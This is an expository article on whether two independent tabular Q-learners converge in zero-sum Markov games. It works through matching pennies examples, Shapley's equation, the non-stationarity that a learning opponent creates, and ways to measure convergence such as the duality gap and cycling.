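# Two opponents learning at once in a Markov game: non-stationarity and the convergence of tabular Q-learning

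## What game are the two agents playing, and what would count as a solution?

Q-learning is a method by which a program, called an agent, learns through trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and it is among the oldest algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards instead of examples of correct behavior. Mathematicians soon proved that Q-learning finds the best behavior when one agent learns in a world with fixed rules. When two agents with opposed goals both use Q-learning in a game, each one's rewards depend on what the other is currently doing, so the proof no longer applies. Researchers have asked since the early 1990s whether two such agents still settle on good play. Answering this requires an exact model of the game and an exact definition of good play,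 and game theory had both by the 1950s.

### One agent learning alone

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities p(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' afterwards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1−0.95) = 20.

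A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy gives, for each state, fixed probabilities of choosing each action, whatever the time and however the agent got there. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. Watkins's method works with a slightly finer quantity, the value of an action in a state. Let Q*(s,a) be what the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and acts as well as possible ever after. Then

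Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) max_a' Q*(s',a').

This recursion has exactly one solution. An agent that has this solution needs no other information to act optimally, because taking the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal deterministic policy.

The learner does not know r or p. It keeps a Q-table, with one entry for each pair of state and action, and corrects a single entry after each step. If it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s', the update is

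Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way the entry moves toward the target in square brackets. Suppose the entry is 8, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The target is then 10.5, and the entry moves to 8.25.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the whole table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and two other conditions hold. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes over each state-action pair's successive visits must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise from individual rewards die away. Step sizes of 1/(n+1) on the nth visit meet the second condition.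 A constant step size of 0.1 does not, because its squares have an infinite sum, and with random rewards the entry keeps fluctuating. Step sizes that shrink like 1/n² also fail, because their sum is finite and learning can stall before the entry reaches the right value.

Because the agent must keep trying every action endlessly, it can't always take the one that currently looks best. An early run of bad luck could make it abandon a good action permanently. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the best-looking action except on a small random share of its moves. The table still converges to the optimal values, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives from this that the policy of always picking the highest entry also becomes optimal in the limit.

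Watkins and Dayan proved their theorem by building an artificial decision process from the learner's experience. Each step is recorded on a card with its state, action, reward, next state and step size α. To take action a in state s in the artificial process, one searches the deck from the newest card back for a card with that state and action. With probability α, one replays that card, collecting its reward and moving to its next state; otherwise one keeps searching. The learner's Q-table after n steps is exactly the optimal table of this process. As the deck grows, the process's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so its optimal table approaches Q*. This last step requires every card to be drawn from the same fixed rewards and probabilities, and that condition fails in a game when the opponent changes policy.

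For a single agent, the convergence of tabular Q-learning is firmly established. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces later proofs, including John Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof, which brought in the general theory of stochastic approximation. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first proof checked line by line by a computer, using the proof assistant Lean. In Zhang's version, the agent follows a fixed policy, and step sizes shrink with time instead of with the number of visits to each state-action pair. This is closer to what practitioners do, but it makes the proof harder because one must show that the step sizes used for each pair still add up to infinity.

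### Two agents with opposed goals

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) extended game theory from single contests to games that move among states. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied the model to learning agents, arguing that a Markov decision process can include other agents only as part of the environment, which means assuming their behavior never changes.

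In a two-player Markov game, both agents see the state s and act at the same time, with agent 1 picking action a and agent 2 picking action b. The state and the two actions determine the reward r(s,a,b) and the probabilities p(s'|s,a,b) of the next state. In the zero-sum case, agent 1 receives r and agent 2 receives −r. As Littman points out, a game in which the opponent has only one action is a Markov decision process, and a game with only one state is a matrix game, in which one player picks a row and the other a column.

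If the two players' payoffs add up to a constant c at every step, subtracting c/2 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. This lowers every policy's value by the same amount, (c/2)/(1−γ), so preferences don't change. Shapley's own version had no discount factor. Instead, the game had some positive chance of ending after every move, as Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, treats the two formulations as equivalent, with a discount factor of 0.95 corresponding to a 5% chance that each move is the last.

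V_{x,y}(s) is agent 1's expected discounted reward from state s when agent 1 uses stationary policy x and agent 2 uses stationary policy y. A best response to y is a policy x that maximizes V_{x,y}(s) for every state s. Finding one is a single-agent problem, because a fixed opponent amounts to extra randomness in the rewards and transitions, so a deterministic best response always exists.

A pair of policies that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium. Neither agent can gain by changing policy alone. In zero-sum games the idea coincides with a more cautious-sounding one, in which each agent picks the policy that does best against its worst possible opponent:

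v(s) = max_x min_y V_{x,y}(s) = min_y max_x V_{x,y}(s).

The number v(s) is the minimax value of the state. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give this value. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, note that discounted games with any payoffs, not just zero-sum ones, have equilibria in stationary policies, but that the value is not unique in general. Many of the zero-sum results below depend on that uniqueness.

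Most pairs of policies are not equilibria, and the duality gap measures how far off they are. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

gap(x,y) = max_x' V_{x',y}(s) − min_y' V_{x,y'}(s).

Agent 1 can gain at most the first term minus V_{x,y}(s), and agent 2 can gain at most V_{x,y}(s) minus the second term. These two gains add up to the gap because V_{x,y}(s) cancels. Neither gain can be negative, so the gap is zero from every state exactly when the pair (x, y) is an equilibrium. Some works, including *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), call it the Nash gap.

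### Matching pennies and the need for random play

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the opponent matters. Each player shows one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ; the other player's payoff is the reverse. Let the matcher show heads with probability x and the opponent with probability y. The coins agree with probability xy + (1−x)(1−y), and the matcher's expected payoff, the chance of agreeing minus the chance of differing, simplifies to

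(2x−1)(2y−1).

If y is above one half, the matcher should always show heads. If x is above one half, the opponent should always show tails. The only point where neither player can gain by changing strategy is x = y = 1/2, where the value of the game is 0. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) also gives this as the game's unique equilibrium.

Here the matcher's best response earns |2y−1| and the opponent's best response holds the matcher to −|2x−1|, so the gap is |2x−1| + |2y−1|. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, for instance, the matcher expects 0.08. The matcher could gain 0.32 by always showing heads, raising its expected payoff to 0.4. The opponent could gain 0.28 by always showing tails, lowering the matcher's expected payoff to −0.2. The gap is the sum of these gains, 0.6.

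No deterministic policy is safe in this game, because an opponent who knows your fixed choice beats it every time. Littman's example of the same problem is rock, paper, scissors. Randomness is a defense against being "second guessed", and the players need it only because they move at once. If they took turns, the second mover would see the first mover's coin and win every round, even if the first mover had tossed it. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) describes the same advantage for the second mover in alternating games generally.

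Players take turns in chess and Go. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) models such games by making whose turn it is part of the state. Only one player has a real choice in each state, and that player can take the best option without having to guess a simultaneous move, so some optimal policy is always deterministic. When both players move at once, each player's best option depends on what the other is about to do. In matching pennies, whatever pair of moves they choose, one player would have done better by switching.

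This is a problem for Q-learning even if its values converge. If the opponent plays heads half the time, the matcher earns 0 on average from either heads or tails. The correct Q-table therefore has two equal entries, which don't specify that the matcher should play each action with probability 1/2. The equilibrium policy earns the matcher nothing extra against this opponent, and its only advantage is that the opponent can't exploit it.

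### Shapley's equation

With more than one state, a move affects both the immediate payoff and where the game goes next. Shapley dealt with this by packing the future into the present payoff. Suppose the value v(s') of every possible next state is known. Then the choice in state s is a one-shot matrix game, the stage game, whose payoff for actions a and b is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of s must be the minimax value of that stage game:

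v(s) = val [ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a,b) v(s') ],

where val takes the minimax value of the matrix whose rows are agent 1's actions and whose columns are agent 2's. If agent 2 has just one action, val becomes a plain maximum and the equation is the one for a single agent.

Although v appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Changing the entries of a matrix by at most d changes its minimax value by at most d. So if two guesses at v differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side to each gives results that differ by at most γd. Repeating this from any starting guess therefore converges to the solution, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Once v is known, solving each state's stage game gives an equilibrium policy for that state. These policies are stationary, so neither player gains anything from remembering the past.

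Raghavan works a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1 each player has two actions. If both choose the first, agent 1 receives 3; if both choose the second, agent 1 receives 1. In either case the game stays in state 1. If their choices differ, agent 1 receives 0 and the game moves permanently to state 2, where every payoff is 0. The stage game in state 1 has 3 + 0.5v and 1 + 0.5v on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where v is the value of state 1. Starting from the guess v = 0, the repeated calculation gives 0.75, then about 0.977, then about 1.043, and converges to the true value (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.070. At that value, agent 1 should choose the first action about 30% of the time. The value and the probabilities are irrational even though the payoffs are whole numbers, so a learner can approach them but never reach them exactly.

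Littman made the stage game learnable with a joint Q-table over both players' actions, Q(s,a,b), which holds an estimate of the full matrix in each state. An independent learner is a plain Q-learner that treats its opponent as part of the environment. It sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and keeps only a local table Q(s,a), in which each entry averages over whatever the opponent happened to be doing.

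### Matching pennies with two states

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies learning agents in a two-state version of matching pennies. In state A, agent 1 scores 1 if the coins match and agent 2 scores 1 if they do not. In state B, the roles are reversed. The state switches when agent 1 plays heads and stays the same when agent 1 plays tails, so agent 2 has no direct influence on the next state.

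| State | Agent 1 plays | Scores if agent 2 plays heads | Scores if agent 2 plays tails | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | B |
| A | tails | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | A |
| B | heads | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | A |
| B | tails | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | B |

(In each pair of scores, agent 1's comes first.)

The two agents' scores add up to 1 at every step, so subtracting 1/2 from each gives a zero-sum game with payoffs of +1/2 and −1/2. If both states have value 0 in this game, future play adds nothing to the payoffs, and each stage game is matching pennies with payoffs of ±1/2, which also has value 0. Zero values therefore satisfy Shapley's equation, and because the equation has only one solution, they are the values of the two states. The only optimal play in either stage game is for both agents to choose heads with probability 1/2, so that is the equilibrium in both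 states.

With the half points added back, each agent averages 1/2 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1−γ). Geng and colleagues often set γ to 0.95, which makes the value 10 for each agent in each state. At equilibrium, all four entries of each agent's correct local Q-table are 10. Agent 1's joint table has 10.5 wherever agent 1 scores and 9.5 wherever agent 2 does.

At equilibrium, agent 1 gains nothing from controlling the switch, because A and B are worth the same. Control becomes useful when agent 2 makes a mistake in one state. Suppose agent 2 plays heads 60% of the time in A and 50% in B, with γ at 0.95. In A, agent 1 should now play heads, which scores 0.6 on average and moves the game to B. In B, both actions score 0.5 on average, but agent 1 should strictly prefer heads because it leads back to A, where agent 2 is making the mistake. This best response is worth about 11.03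 from A, compared with 10 for playing heads and tails equally often. So an error by one player in one state gives the other player a reason to change its behavior in a state where neither has made an error.

*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) frames almost the same game as a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper tries to match the kicker's side and the two swap roles when the state changes. There, the game leaves the first state when agent 1 picks left and the second when agent 1 picks right, whereas in the version of Geng and colleagues heads always switches the state. By the same argument, the equilibrium of the penalty game is to pick each side with equal probability in both states. The penalty game's rewards include an extra factor of 1−γ, so its value is 0.5 at every discount factor, and a learning curve that levels off at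 0.5 there corresponds to one that levels off at 10 here.

When γ is 0.95, the duality gap in the two-state game ranges from 0 to 20, because the players divide a total discounted reward of 20. Every pair of deterministic stationary policies has a gap of 20, since an agent that knows its opponent's move in each state can win every step. Always taking the highest entry in a Q-table without ties is a deterministic stationary policy.

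## Why does each agent face a changing environment?

An opponent with a fixed policy only adds randomness to an independent learner's rewards and transitions, but if the opponent is also learning, the distribution of those rewards and transitions changes over time.

### Averaging over the opponent

Suppose agent 2 uses a stationary policy y, and let y(b|s) be the probability that it picks action b in state s. When agent 1 takes action a in state s, its expected reward is an average over agent 2's possible actions, and so is its chance of landing in each next state:

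r_y(s,a) = Σ_b y(b|s) r(s,a,b)

p_y(s'|s,a) = Σ_b y(b|s) p(s'|s,a,b)

Neither formula depends on agent 2's action. Together with the original states and discount factor, the formulas define an ordinary Markov decision process for agent 1, called the induced decision process. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) defines this process for any number of players and indexes it by time, because a player faces a new one whenever the others change their policies. Every policy of agent 1 has the same value in the induced process as in the game against y, so solving the induced process gives a best response to y.

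Both formulas use y's probabilities as weights, so their values generally change with y in any state where agent 2's action matters. In state A of two-state matching pennies, agent 1 scores when the coins match. If agent 2 plays heads with probability 0.8, agent 1's expected reward is 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails. If that probability falls to 0.3, these expected rewards become 0.3 and 0.7.

Agent 1's transition probabilities stay the same as agent 2 learns, because only agent 1's coin decides whether the state switches. Agent 2's expected rewards and transition probabilities both change as agent 1 learns, since its chance of leaving a state equals agent 1's heads probability there. Suppose agent 1 raises its heads probability in A from 0.4 to 0.6 and plays heads half the time in B. Agent 2 scores in A when the coins differ, so its best action there changes from heads to tails, but the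 expected reward for the best action remains 0.6. The game now leaves A more often, and A is the only state where agent 1 favors one side of the coin. With γ at 0.95, agent 2's maximum expected discounted return from A therefore drops from about 11.16 to 10.96, entirely because of the change in transitions.

The table below shows agent 1's correct local Q-table, the solution of its induced process, before and after agent 2 changes its policy in state A. Agent 2 plays heads half the time in state B throughout, and γ is 0.95.

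| State | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays heads 80% of the time in A | Agent 2 plays heads 30% of the time in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | 13.08 | 13.41 |
| A | tails | 12.62 | 14.00 |
| B | heads | 12.92 | 13.80 |
| B | tails | 12.78 | 13.61 |

Agent 1's best action in A switches from heads to tails. Its entries for B also change, even though agent 2 plays the same way in B as before, because each entry includes the discounted value of the next state.

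### The convergence proof, premise by premise

Let H be the operation that puts any Q-table into the right-hand side of the equation for Q*, which replaces each entry with its expected target. Q* is the one table that H leaves unchanged. If Δ = Q − Q* is the learner's current error and n is the noise, meaning the gap between the target the agent sampled and its expected value, then each update to an entry has the form

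Δ ← (1−α) Δ + α (HQ − Q*) + α n.

H is a contraction, so the largest entry of HQ − Q* is at most γ times the largest entry of Δ. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) uses this to prove convergence through a series of shrinking bounds on the error. The paper deals with reaching a target state, but the same steps work for discounted rewards. If the error stays below some bound from a certain time on, the contraction shrinks it toward γ times that bound. The accumulated noise eventually adds only a small fraction of the bound, so the error falls below a lower bound and the argument repeats. With γ at 0.95 and an allowance of 0.02 for the noise, each bound is 97% of the one before, so the bounds halve about every 23 rounds and the error goes to zero.

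*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the convergence theorem for a single agent and requires fixed rewards and transition probabilities, in addition to Watkins and Dayan's conditions on visits and step sizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Q-learning as a sampled version of the contraction, in which exploration ensures that the agent gets data on every entry of the Q-table. So the proof needs a fixed operator H, noise that averages out, and infinitely many visits to every entry.

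In a game, an agent can still visit every state infinitely often, but this may depend on its opponent. In two-state matching pennies, for example, agent 2 can't switch the state. If agent 1 chooses at random on 10% of its moves, it plays heads at least 5% of the time in each state, so agent 2 keeps seeing both states.

The noise premise holds at each moment because agent 2 draws its action from its current policy, so agent 1's target is right on average for the current induced process. But an average over a long period mixes different processes. If agent 2 played heads in A with probability 0.8 during agent 1's first 500 tries of heads and 0.3 during the next 500, agent 1's average reward for heads would be about 0.55, which is wrong for both periods.

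The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning assumes a fixed operator, but here the operator changes with the opponent's policy. Each policy y_t has its own operator H_t, which is still a contraction, but its solution Q*_t also depends on the policy. Measuring the error against this moving solution adds a term Q*_t − Q*_{t+1} at each step, which isn't multiplied by the step size and need not average to zero. If the solution can move by d at every step and the agent updates every entry each time, the contraction argument, ignoring noise, cannot guarantee an error below d/(α(1−γ)). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, that is 200d.

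Learning doesn't necessarily fail when the environment changes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that independent learners may fail to converge but can do well in practice. In fictitious play, which Ozdaglar and colleagues review, each player assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed and plays the best response to the opponent's past actions. Both assumptions are wrong, yet Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with one state.

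### Values learned against an older opponent

Q-learning also bootstraps, meaning that its target includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* that the correct local Q-value depends on both the opponent's current strategy and the values of later states, which in turn depend on strategies that are still changing. So an agent that knows exactly how its opponent is currently playing in one state could still have the wrong Q-values for that state.

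Suppose agent 1's table matches the 80% column above when agent 2 drops to 30% and stays there. The correct entry for heads in A rises from 13.08 to 13.41. But agent 1's targets for heads at first average 0.3 + 0.95 × 12.92, or about 12.58, because they combine the new average reward of 0.3 with the old value of B, which should now be 13.80. Agent 1 therefore starts by lowering an entry it should raise. Its entries for B don't move on average at first, because the rewards in B are the same as before and the change can reach those entries only through the entries for A.

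Recovery can be slow even if agent 2 never changes again. Once tails has the highest entry in A, the target for that entry is 0.7 plus 0.95 times the entry. With a step size of 0.1, each update closes on average 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of the remaining gap, so closing 90% of it takes about 460 updates. A single agent has the same delay, but its correct Q-values don't change in the meantime. A learning opponent is likely to change again long before the 460 updates are complete. Sayin and colleagues address this by updating the value estimates more slowly than the local Q-values, so that the stage games look almost fixed while the agents adapt to each other.

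### No step size is right

The step size determines how quickly an agent forgets old targets. With a constant step of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old entry, so after 22 updates that entry's weight is 0.9^22, a little under 10%. With steps of 1/n on the nth visit, the entry is a plain average of all its targets. After 1,000 visits, it takes another 9,000 for the first 1,000 targets to shrink to 10% of the average, and after a million visits it takes nine million more. Averaging satisfies Watkins and Dayan's step-size conditions, but the learner adapts more slowly the longer it plays, so it cannot keep up with an opponent that keeps changing at a steady pace.

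A constant step size tracks a changing opponent better than averaging does, but its estimates stay noisy. If a Q-table entry tracks only an immediate reward of 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, the average of 1,000 rewards has a standard error of about 0.016. With a constant step of 0.1, the entry's standard deviation stays at about 0.115 however many more visits it gets, the same as for an average of 19 rewards. An agent with that much noise can't reliably tell an opponent who plays heads half the time from one who plays heads 60% of the time.

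*Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that when one agent learns in a fixed environment with a constant step size, its Q-table converges only in distribution, meaning that the entries keep fluctuating but their probability distribution settles. The average of the limiting distribution differs from Q* by an amount that depends on the step size. One cause is the maximum in the target, since the largest of several noisy entries tends to exceed the true maximum. So a constant step size generally rules out exact convergence even when the opponent is fixed.

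Q-learning keeps some guarantees if the environment changes only a little. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) let rewards and transitions vary as long as the changes stay bounded in the limit, and prove a relaxed form of convergence that covers Q-learning. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* shows that Q-learning finds a near-optimal value function when the environment varies slightly. In two-state matching pennies, if agent 2 keeps its heads probabilities within 0.01 of fixed values, agent 1's correct entries stay within 0.01/(1−0.95) = 0.2 of a fixed table.

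Two epsilon-greedy learners don't meet this condition. If an agent makes 10% of its moves at random between two actions, it plays heads 95% of the time when the entry for heads is slightly higher and 5% of the time when it is slightly lower. A little noise in its table can therefore switch it between these two policies, which abruptly changes the opponent's environment.

### Fixed, settling, learning and arbitrary opponents

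The severity of non-stationarity depends on what the opponent does, and an opponent with a fixed policy causes none. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats the opponent's policy as a parameter of the best response and concludes that single-agent algorithms are enough when the opponent isn't learning.

If an opponent changes for a while and then settles down, this result still holds but takes longer to reach. As the opponent's policy approaches a limit, the operators H_t approach a single operator and the drift term goes to zero. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the weight of what the agent learned early on also goes to zero. The delay can be long, as with the 9,000 extra visits above.

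An opponent that learns by the same rule is harder to handle, because each agent's learning changes the other's environment. Agent 2's policy depends on its Q-table, which depends on what agent 1 played earlier. To predict its reward, agent 1 would therefore need to know agent 2's table as well as the current state. If both agents use constant step sizes and a fixed exploration rule, the state and the two tables together form a random process whose rules don't change. Each agent sees only part of that process, so it faces an environment that keeps shifting. Whether the agents settle depends on the long-run behavior of the whole process, which the single-agent proof doesn't cover.

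When an opponent can change its policy arbitrarily, the learner in effect faces a sequence of changing decision processes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can't see such an opponent's actions. The opponent may also know the learner's algorithm in advance. The paper measures the change by how often the opponent switches policy and how widely its policies vary. The paper's algorithm, which is not Q-learning, adapts to both without needing either as an input. Its total reward is compared with the value of a game in which the opponent may use only the policies it actually played. Against a fixed opponent, the shortfall after K rounds of play grows roughly like √K, and in the worst case like K^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000. If the reward is instead compared with that of the best fixed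 policy in hindsight, the worst-case shortfall grows exponentially with the length of a round.

### Rational and convergent learning

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposes two criteria for a learning algorithm that may face different kinds of opponents. An algorithm is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the opponent settles on a stationary policy. It is convergent if the agents reach an equilibrium when they all use it (self-play).

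An algorithm can easily be convergent without being rational, or rational without being convergent. An agent that always plays heads half the time in matching pennies is convergent, but it averages a payoff of zero against an opponent that always plays heads, when it could win every round. Q-learning is rational if its exploration fades away, because once the opponent settles on a fixed strategy, Q-learning faces an ordinary single-agent problem. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) examined several earlier algorithms and found that each lacked one of the two properties. Their own algorithm learns quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. They proved that it converges in self-play only for a restricted class of one-state games, and tested it experimentally on other games.

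If two rational learners both settle, they must settle on an equilibrium, because each has found a best response to the other's final policy. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2006) use this to argue that applying Q-learning to games is "not an altogether unreasonable idea", even though doing so violates its stationarity assumption. They also point out that when the opponent adapts, an agent might do better by giving up some reward now to influence the opponent's later behavior than by playing a best response. Rationality doesn't address this, since it concerns only opponents that eventually stop changing.

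In matching pennies, no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. A Q-learner whose exploration fades away can settle only on a deterministic policy, unless two entries in its Q-table tie exactly. Without such a tie, the policies of two such learners can't both settle, even if their Q-values converge.

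## How can one tell whether two learners have converged?

People who train two agents against each other usually judge convergence from reward curves, Q-values, action frequencies or win rates. In a zero-sum game, all of these can look stable while both policies keep changing and either agent would lose heavily to an opponent that knew its current policy.

### A cycle that resembles equilibrium

Suppose two agents play one-state matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 and keep repeating the four rounds below. After each round, the player that is losing on average switches to mostly showing the other side of the coin.

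| Round | Matcher's chance of heads (x) | Opponent's chance of heads (y) | Matcher's expected reward | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.64 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.64 | 1.6 |
| Averaged policies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Over a full cycle, the matcher's average reward is 0, the value of the game. Each player shows heads half the time, and each of the four combinations of coins comes up a quarter of the time. An equilibrium pair would produce the same averages. But the gap, |2x−1| + |2y−1|, is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 in every round, out of a maximum of 2. Only the averaged policies have a gap of 0, and neither player ever uses them.

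Smoothing over too many rounds can hide the cycle in a reward curve. If each row of the table lasted 1,000 rounds, a curve smoothed over 100 rounds would swing between 0.64 and −0.64, but one smoothed over 4,000 rounds would be flat at 0. The curve can also be flat when the players' strategies are fixed but not an equilibrium. If the matcher tosses a fair coin and the opponent always shows heads, the average reward stays at 0, but the matcher could win every round by always showing heads, so the gap is 1.

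When a single agent learns alone, a rising reward curve shows that it is improving. In a zero-sum game, each agent's reward curve is the negative of the other's, so a rise may only mean that the opponent got worse. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that reward against a training partner measures the pair of policies, not either policy alone.

The four-round cycle is artificial, but real learning rules cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who keep a running total of what each action would have earned and adjust their play continuously. In the best-known case, each player picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of these totals. In matching pennies, this rule keeps the product x(1−x)y(1−y) constant. The product is 0.0625 at equilibrium and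 0.0081 at all four pairs in the table, so players who start at (0.9, 0.9) keep passing through those pairs and never reach equilibrium. Their gap moves between about 0.93 and 1.6.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that such cycling occurs in all zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. In these games, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The time averages of these paths still converge to equilibrium, as *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when play proceeds in discrete rounds, the actual play concentrates near pairs of deterministic strategies, although equilibrium in matching pennies requires each player to choose each action with probability one half.

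### Time average, last iterate and value estimates

Let x_t and y_t be the policies in use at step t, and let x̄_T and ȳ_T be their averages over the first T steps. The time average converges if gap(x̄_T, ȳ_T) goes to zero, and the last iterate converges if gap(x_t, y_t) does. A learner's value estimates converge if its estimate for each state s approaches the minimax value v(s). In the cycle above, the time average converges but the last iterate does not.

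The average of the gaps, which is 1.6 in the cycle, differs from the gap of the average policies. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) call it best-iterate convergence when the average of the gaps goes to zero. This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, but it rules out a cycle like this one.

Time averages converge so often because of a short calculation about regret. A player's regret is how much more per round the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual sequence of play. Let u(x,y) be the matcher's expected payoff. Because u is linear in y, the average of u(x',y_t) over all rounds equals u(x',ȳ_T). The two regrets are therefore

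matcher's regret = max_x' u(x',ȳ_T) − average reward

opponent's regret = average reward − min_y' u(x̄_T,y').

The average reward cancels in the sum, leaving exactly gap(x̄_T, ȳ_T). If both players use algorithms whose regret goes to zero, their average policies approach equilibrium, a result that *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) credits to Freund and Schapire (1999). This calculation does not involve the gap of the current policies. Both players have zero regret over each full cycle in the table, so regret cannot distinguish the cycle from equilibrium.

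With several states, the calculation fails because the opponent's policy also affects which states come next, so the value is no longer linear in that policy. Many guarantees for Markov games concern averages or mixtures of past policies, and Zhang (2026) warns in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that they don't imply that the policies in use converge. Averages can fail even with one state if the payoffs vary over time, as Fiez and Sim (2021) show in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* for payoffs that change periodically around a fixed equilibrium. Something similar could happen in a Markov game, because the payoffs of each stage game shift as the learners revise their value estimates.

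Value estimates can converge even when the policies converge in neither sense. In the example of the fair coin against constant heads, a running average of the rewards converges to 0, the correct value. Cai and colleagues point out that Sayin and colleagues proved convergence for the value estimates of their decentralized Q-learning but not for its policies, which might still cycle.

Any of these outcomes can produce a reward curve that is flat at 0. The curve can also be flat at 0 when the value estimates are wrong, because rewards depend on the Q-values only through the policies. If both entries of a softmax player's Q-table still have their initial value of 5, the player chooses each action with equal probability and averages 0, although its value estimate is off by 5.

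The kind of convergence that matters depends on which policy someone will use afterwards. If the agents have to play well while they learn, the last iterate matters. If training only has to produce one good policy, the average policy is enough, and a tabular learner can store it with little overhead. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues note in *The Harder Path* (2025) that it is unclear how to average neural network policies. This difficulty has helped drive research on last-iterate guarantees, some of which now have proven rates.

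### Q-values, action frequencies and win rates

Q-values can stop moving because the step size has shrunk. With rewards between −1 and 1 in a one-state game without discounting, an entry with step size 1/n moves by at most 2/n on its nth update. After 10,000 updates it moves by at most 0.0002, whatever the opponent does, so changes will always eventually fall below a convergence threshold such as 0.001. The settled values may also fail to reveal cycling. Over a full cycle in the table, the matcher averages 0 from heads and 0 from tails, so averaged entries approach their equilibrium values while both players cycle.

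Action frequencies have a similar weakness. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) classed a run as stable if the joint frequencies of both players' actions were about the same in its first and second halves. The cycle above passes this test whenever each half contains many full cycles. The test also wrongly classed some runs as unstable, since only 92.0% passed when both players always chose at random.

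In that experiment, which covered many kinds of one-state games, even the least stable algorithm passed the test in 87.0% of its runs. However, stable runs did not always reach an equilibrium. AWESOME, which was designed to reach equilibrium when it plays itself, was mostly stable but reached an equilibrium in only 54.3% of its runs across all opponents.

Win rates against fixed opponents show only how a policy does against those opponents. In matching pennies, an equilibrium player is a particularly poor test because every policy, good or bad, averages 0 against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found a milder version of this problem in Leduc poker, a very small poker game. A near-equilibrium player beat a weak neural-network player by 0.72 per game, only 30% of what a best response would have won.

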